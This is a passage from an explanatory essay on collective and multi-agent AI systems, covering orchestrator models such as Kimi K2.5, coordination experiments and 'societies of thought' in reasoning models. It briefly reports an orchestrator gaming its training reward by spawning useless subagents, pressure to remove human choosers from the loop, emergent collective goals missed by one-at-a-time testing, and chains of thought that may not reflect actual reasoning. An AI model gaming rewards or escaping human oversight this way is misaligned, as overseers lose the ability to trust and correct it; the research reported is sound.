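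Developers mostly test AI systems one at a time, so they could miss such abilities and goals. Hammond and colleagues admit that their discussion is speculative. They knew of no case of collective agency among advanced AI agents, or of any that posed an obvious risk. The closest example they cite is a swarm of simple robots that built large structures without central control. But they suggest that AI systems might form a higher-level agent more easily than animals do, partly because AI systems can copy themselves and share information.

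### General work without a unified agent

In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler gave a more reassuring picture of the same kind of system. He argued that AI could come to do almost any intellectual work as a collection of services, each built for a limited task such as translating documents or designing circuits. Other services would develop new ones when people needed them. Even large plans could be made this way, with some services proposing options, others criticising them, and people choosing among the results. The collection would be generally capable without being a unified agent with goals of its own.

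Hammond and colleagues cite Drexler's services as a case where emergent capabilities matter. A single service may be safe because it works in a narrow field or doesn't plan far ahead, but a combination of services could overcome those limits. They compare this to the actor-critic system, whose two parts can plan for the long term only when they work together. They also expect systems that act autonomously to have a competitive advantage over systems that wait for a person. If so, companies will be tempted to remove the people who, in Drexler's picture, choose among the options.

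These replies don't refute Drexler's main claim that general capability doesn't require a unified agent, but they give reasons to doubt that developers will keep to his design. If an AI system, rather than a person, chooses each service's task and passes on the results, that system is a manager. Developers are already building such systems.

### Orchestrators made by prompting

The simplest way to make an orchestrator is to give a language model written instructions for running a team. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) describes how Anthropic did this for Claude Research, a tool that answers complex questions by having several copies of Claude look for information. The instructions defined roles for the subagents (the copies that carry out parts of a task), such as searching and adding citations, and specified how many subagents the lead agent should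 start. On Anthropic's internal test, the group did 90.2 percent better than a single copy of Claude Opus 4, though it used almost four times as many tokens.

Epoch AI expected this method to be temporary. Instructions written in advance can't anticipate every task, and developers could instead train a model by trial and error to decide how many subagents to start and what each should do. Less than six months later, the Chinese company Moonshot AI described a model trained this way.

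### An orchestrator trained by reward

Moonshot AI's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes a language model with tools for creating subagents and giving them tasks. This model, the orchestrator, comes from the same family as its subagents. During training, the subagents were fixed copies of earlier versions, and only the orchestrator's weights changed. The team froze the subagents because a right or wrong final answer doesn't show which subagents did their jobs well, so training everything at once would have made it hard to assign credit. Kobayashi and colleagues had likewise found that their metacontroller became useful only when they froze the network beneath it.

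The reward for an attempt has three parts:

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

Here $r_{\text{perf}}$ measures how good the final answer is, $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, and $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards it when subagents complete their tasks. The weights on the last two rewards, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, shrink to zero during training.

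The additional rewards address two failures. In what the team calls serial collapse, the orchestrator does all the work itself and never learns to delegate. In spurious parallelism, it creates many subagents to collect the reward for doing so, without dividing the task in a useful way. An invented example, with both $\lambda$s at 0.2, shows how the rewards work early in training, when the orchestrator still delegates badly:

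| What the orchestrator does | Parallel | Finish | Answer quality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Divides the task, and half the subagents finish | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Creates many subagents with pointless tasks | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

If training rewarded only the answer, the orchestrator would earn the most by working alone, and training would discourage delegation before the orchestrator became good at it. With the additional rewards, it earns the most by dividing the task. Once it has learned to divide tasks well, its answers may be good enough that it no longer needs those rewards.

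Training also limited the time an attempt could take, which the team measured in critical steps. If the work proceeds in stages $t$, the orchestrator takes $S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}$ steps in a stage, and subagent $i$ takes $S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}$, then

$$\text{critical steps} = \sum_t \left(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\right)$$

Only the slowest subagent in each stage adds to the number of critical steps. Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to give three subagents tasks of 10, 12 and 30 steps. The stage takes 31 critical steps. If the orchestrator divides the same 52 steps of work into tasks of 17, 17 and 18, the stage takes only 19. Adding a fourth subagent reduces the number only if it shortens the longest task.

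According to Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K2.5*, the model's orchestrator can direct up to 100 subagents without predefined roles. The training tasks included no instruction to work in parallel, but the team chose tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within the limits, such as searching many independent sources.

The technical report compares the trained group with a single copy of the model on three tests:

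| Test | Single agent (%) | With subagents (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, finding obscure facts online | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch, collecting many facts online | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own test of large tasks | 41.6 | 58.3 |

On WideSearch, the group also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast. On BrowseComp, a single agent that cleared its history when its context was full scored 74.9 percent, so most of the group's improvement there may come from giving each subagent a fresh, short context, and less from good management. Moonshot's own test included tasks designed to reward dividing the work.

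Creating more subagents doesn't necessarily save more time. *SwarmBench* (2026) compared several models as orchestrators and found that Kimi K2.5 kept the most subagents running at once but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) surveys this kind of training. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was the only industrial system in the survey whose developer had explicitly disclosed training the orchestrator by reinforcement learning. According to the survey, Moonshot hasn't published enough detail for others to reproduce the training.

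Like other orchestrators, Kimi K2.5's was made the manager by its designers. They gave it tools for creating subagents and gave the subagents no comparable power over it. Training determined only how it used those tools. The need for an additional reward also suggests that a model doesn't easily learn to delegate when it can earn a reward by working alone, even if it has all the tools for delegating.

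### A guessing game that needs different roles

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, studied how a group coordinates without an appointed orchestrator, using a game in which ten copies of GPT-4.1 each guess a whole number from 0 to 50. The guesses have to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They can't send messages or see each other's guesses, and they don't know how many agents are playing.

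The game is hard for agents that all think alike. Suppose the target is 123 and each of ten agents keeps guessing the middle of the range that still seems possible. They all start with 25, for a total of 250, which is too high. They then try 12, for a total of 120, which is too low. After a few more rounds they are stuck, because the next possible guess, 13, gives 130. They can reach 123 if three agents guess 13 and seven guess 12, but that requires identical agents to start behaving differently.

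Riedl tested three sets of instructions, with 200 groups for each:

- The plain version explained the game and recommended guessing the middle of the range.
- The persona version also gave each agent an identity, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer who likes classical music.
- The third version kept the personas and told agents to think about what others might guess, consider what roles they might be playing, and complement them.

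To measure coordination, Riedl looked for synergy between the agents. For two agents with current guesses $X_i$ and $X_j$, information about their next pair of guesses $T$ divides into four parts:

$$I(\{X_i,X_j\};T) = U_i + U_j + R + S$$

$U_i$ and $U_j$ are the information about $T$ that only agent $i$ or only agent $j$ reveals, $R$ is what either agent reveals on its own (the redundancy), and $S$ is what only the two together reveal (the synergy). If each agent tossed a coin to guess high or low, and $T$ recorded only whether the two guesses matched, the synergy would be one bit and the other parts zero. If both agents took their guess from the same coin toss, and $T$ recorded that guess, the redundancy would be one bit and the synergy zero.

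A separate measure concerns the whole group. If $V_t$ is how far the total misses the target in round $t$, then

$$S_{\text{group}} = I(V_t;V_{t+1}) - \sum_k I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1})$$

This is positive if the group's current error predicts its next error better than the sum of its members' separate contributions does. Riedl also measured how well three agents' guesses jointly predicted the group's next error, and whether all three predicted it better than the best pair did.

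Such measures can be positive by chance, especially in short games, so Riedl compared them with values from shuffled data. One shuffle swapped guesses between agents within a round, which removes any stable roles. Another rearranged blocks of rounds, which disrupts longer-term patterns in how the agents respond to each other.

| Result with GPT-4.1 | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
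|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Three agents' information about the group's next error | About zero | About zero | Clearly positive |
| Lasting differences between agents | Least | More | Most |

Telling agents to think about others made their behaviour more informative about the group's progress, even though fewer groups showed significant synergy between pairs. Riedl attributes this to the agents forming similar expectations of what the group would do, which made their behaviour partly redundant. The behaviour of three agents predicted the next error no better than that of the best pair, so the coordination didn't depend on anything more complicated than pairs.

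The evidence for synergy is real, but it depends on how the data are analyzed. On the whole-group measure, only about 3.5 percent of individual groups passed the usual significance test, fewer than chance alone would normally produce. The result became highly significant only when Riedl combined the groups. Riedl also sorted guesses into three levels instead of two and compared the groups with simulated agents that didn't coordinate. In that analysis, only the groups told to think about others showed significant synergy between pairs. A different correction of the same data gave the opposite result for those groups.

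Better coordination also didn't clearly help the groups win, since their success rates didn't differ significantly between the three sets of instructions. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups that had both did better. This fits the example with the target of 123, where the agents have to aim for the same total but contribute different amounts.

Riedl repeated the experiment on four other models, with 100 groups for each set of instructions. The percentages of groups that won were:

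| Model | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 14 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53 | 59 | 61 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60 | 75 | 71 |
| Qwen3 235B | 51 | 71 | 58 |

The smallest model mostly stayed stuck between totals that were too high and too low. Qwen3, which reasons at length before answering, often couldn't reconcile the feedback that 8 was too low and 9 too high, because it didn't account for the other agents changing their guesses. Some agents then repeated the same reasoning without ever guessing. Riedl reduced the problem by telling agents to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering it.

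Riedl reports no leader in any of these groups, and the game hardly allowed for one. An agent could influence the others only by changing whether the total was too high or too low, and the others couldn't tell who had changed it. No particular persona made a group significantly more likely to win. The experiment therefore provides evidence that AI systems can coordinate without a manager, but little evidence about whether they would develop one if they could talk. The roles also weren't fully spontaneous, since the clearest ones resulted from instructions to look for roles. Riedl didn't apply the causal test of collective agency.

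### Whether equal agents form a hierarchy

Agents that can communicate have more opportunity to produce a leader. In many systems, though, designers assign the roles, so these systems can't show whether a leader would emerge on its own. *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (2026) cites MetaGPT, which assigns software engineering jobs, and ChatDev, which simulates a software company, as examples. If an agent assigned to be chief executive of a simulated company acts like one, this is only evidence that it follows instructions. The study instead examines groups whose members receive minimal instructions and no roles.

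In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026), groups of agents that organised themselves stayed almost flat. As groups grew from 4 to 64 agents, the depth of the hierarchy rose only from 1 to 2, which the paper interprets as at most two layers of management. The agents also didn't settle into permanent roles. Groups of eight used 5,006 different role names across the experiments, and in groups of 64, more than half of the role names appeared only once.

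Agents in these groups sometimes chose not to take part when they judged that they had little to add. In one experiment, 38 of the 60 agents that didn't contribute had withdrawn on their own. In a comparison group, a coordinator had excluded all 60. So the agents can do at least one of a manager's jobs, deciding who should work on a task, without a manager.

A second layer could still contain temporary managers, much as Baars thought different processors could take turns as the executive. But measuring depth can't show that the upper layer directs the lower one. An agent that summarises the others' work at the end might look like a manager in a diagram without having influenced that work.

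*Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (2026) comes closer to reporting leaders. In sessions of about an hour with 9 to 25 agents, it found a "proto-hierarchy" that changed with the theme the agents were discussing. However, the agents could follow one another, and the system ranked them and displayed scores for how well they predicted events and how unexpected their contributions were. The paper raises the possibility that these features created the hierarchy and proposes repeating the experiment without visible scores. The sessions were also too short to establish whether the same agents kept leading when the theme changed.

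Even without rankings or assigned roles, a hierarchy among language models could be copied from human habits. The models have learned from a lot of text about teams with bosses, project managers and chairs. An agent may call itself the coordinator because people in similar situations do, and the others may go along with it for the same reason. Riedl's agents similarly drew on their personas, and one explained its guess by citing its experience of herding cattle.

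An agent that imitates a leader could still be a real manager if it directed the others towards a goal, but it would be weak evidence that managers arise because interacting systems need them. To separate the two explanations, researchers could start with identical agents, avoid any mention of roles, and vary how much the task benefits from central direction. If leaders appeared equally often in tasks where they were useless, imitation would be the better explanation. Researchers could then swap the apparent leader's messages with another agent's and see whether the group behaved differently. They would also have to check whether the leader just had better information, since a well-informed ant can determine a colony's decision without holding any special position.

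### A society inside one model

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, write that a group of this kind already exists inside every reasoning model, which is a language model that has learned through reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before it answers. They describe the group as a "society of thought" that debates inside the model, and they expect future AI to grow more like a city than a single giant mind.

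Their evidence comes from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which two of them co-wrote. The study collected the reasoning of six models on 8,262 problems and used another language model to count signs of conversation, such as questions and answers, changes of perspective, disagreement, and attempts to reconcile different views. Questions and answers appeared in about 34 percentage points more of the solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 than of those from DeepSeek-V3, a related model without the same training, after adjusting for the greater length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Signs of conversation were also more common on harder problems.

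The judging model also divided each solution into separate voices and described their personalities and expertise. In one chemistry problem, it found five voices, including a sceptic that rechecked assumptions. Kim and colleagues tested the judging model on transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed. It assigned words to the right speaker 82 percent of the time with two speakers and 69 percent with four. This is decent evidence that it can separate people in a debate, but the voices it finds in a model's reasoning can't be checked this way because there is no true list of speakers.

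Kim and colleagues also tested whether the conversation helps. In a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1, they strengthened a feature that responds to expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" in conversation. On arithmetic puzzles that require combining given numbers to reach a target, the model's accuracy rose from 27.1 to 54.8 percent, and its reasoning contained more questions, disagreement and checking. Weakening the feature lowered accuracy to 23.8 percent.

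They then trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on the same kind of puzzle, with rewards only for correct answers and the right format. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58 percent. Questions and disagreement became more common, although the training did not reward them directly. In another test, the team first trained some copies of the model on dialogues and others on monologues about the same problems, all with correct answers. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the copies trained on dialogues were right 38 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for those trained on monologues.

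*A closer look at the societies of thought paper*, a review on the forum LessWrong, finds much of this convincing, particularly the training experiments. It is more cautious about the "Oh!" feature, because some other process could have increased both the dialogue and the accuracy without the dialogue being useful. In the training experiments, the dialogue and monologue versions of one small model, Qwen, reached almost the same accuracy in the end, while the dialogue version of the other, Llama, stayed well ahead. The review concludes that the study doesn't establish distinct entities with real personalities, and Kim and colleagues don't claim that it does. The reasoning may resemble human conversation partly because the models learned from so much of it.

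As with written plans, the text may not reflect how the model reaches its answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes research in which strings of dots worked in place of a readable chain of thought. It also reports that a model trained only on valid reasoning sometimes wrote invalid steps and still got the right answer. These results make it risky to treat each voice in the text as a separate process inside the model. The dialogue could still be useful, and the training experiments suggest that its form matters.

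The voices also differ from the modules in most of the other systems because one set of weights generates all of them, one token at a time, so they don't run in parallel as separate agents do. It may be more accurate to say that the model has learned to examine a problem from several sides by writing in a style that people often use to do the same.

Even if the voices form a society, there is little sign that it has a manager. As Qwen learned to solve the puzzles, its reasoning contained more disagreement but hardly any more reconciliation, which led Kim and colleagues to suggest that the approaches competed instead of working together. Evans and colleagues compare the reasoning of current models to the transcript of a town hall meeting. They think effective groups also need hierarchy and a division of labour, and they want designers to build these in.
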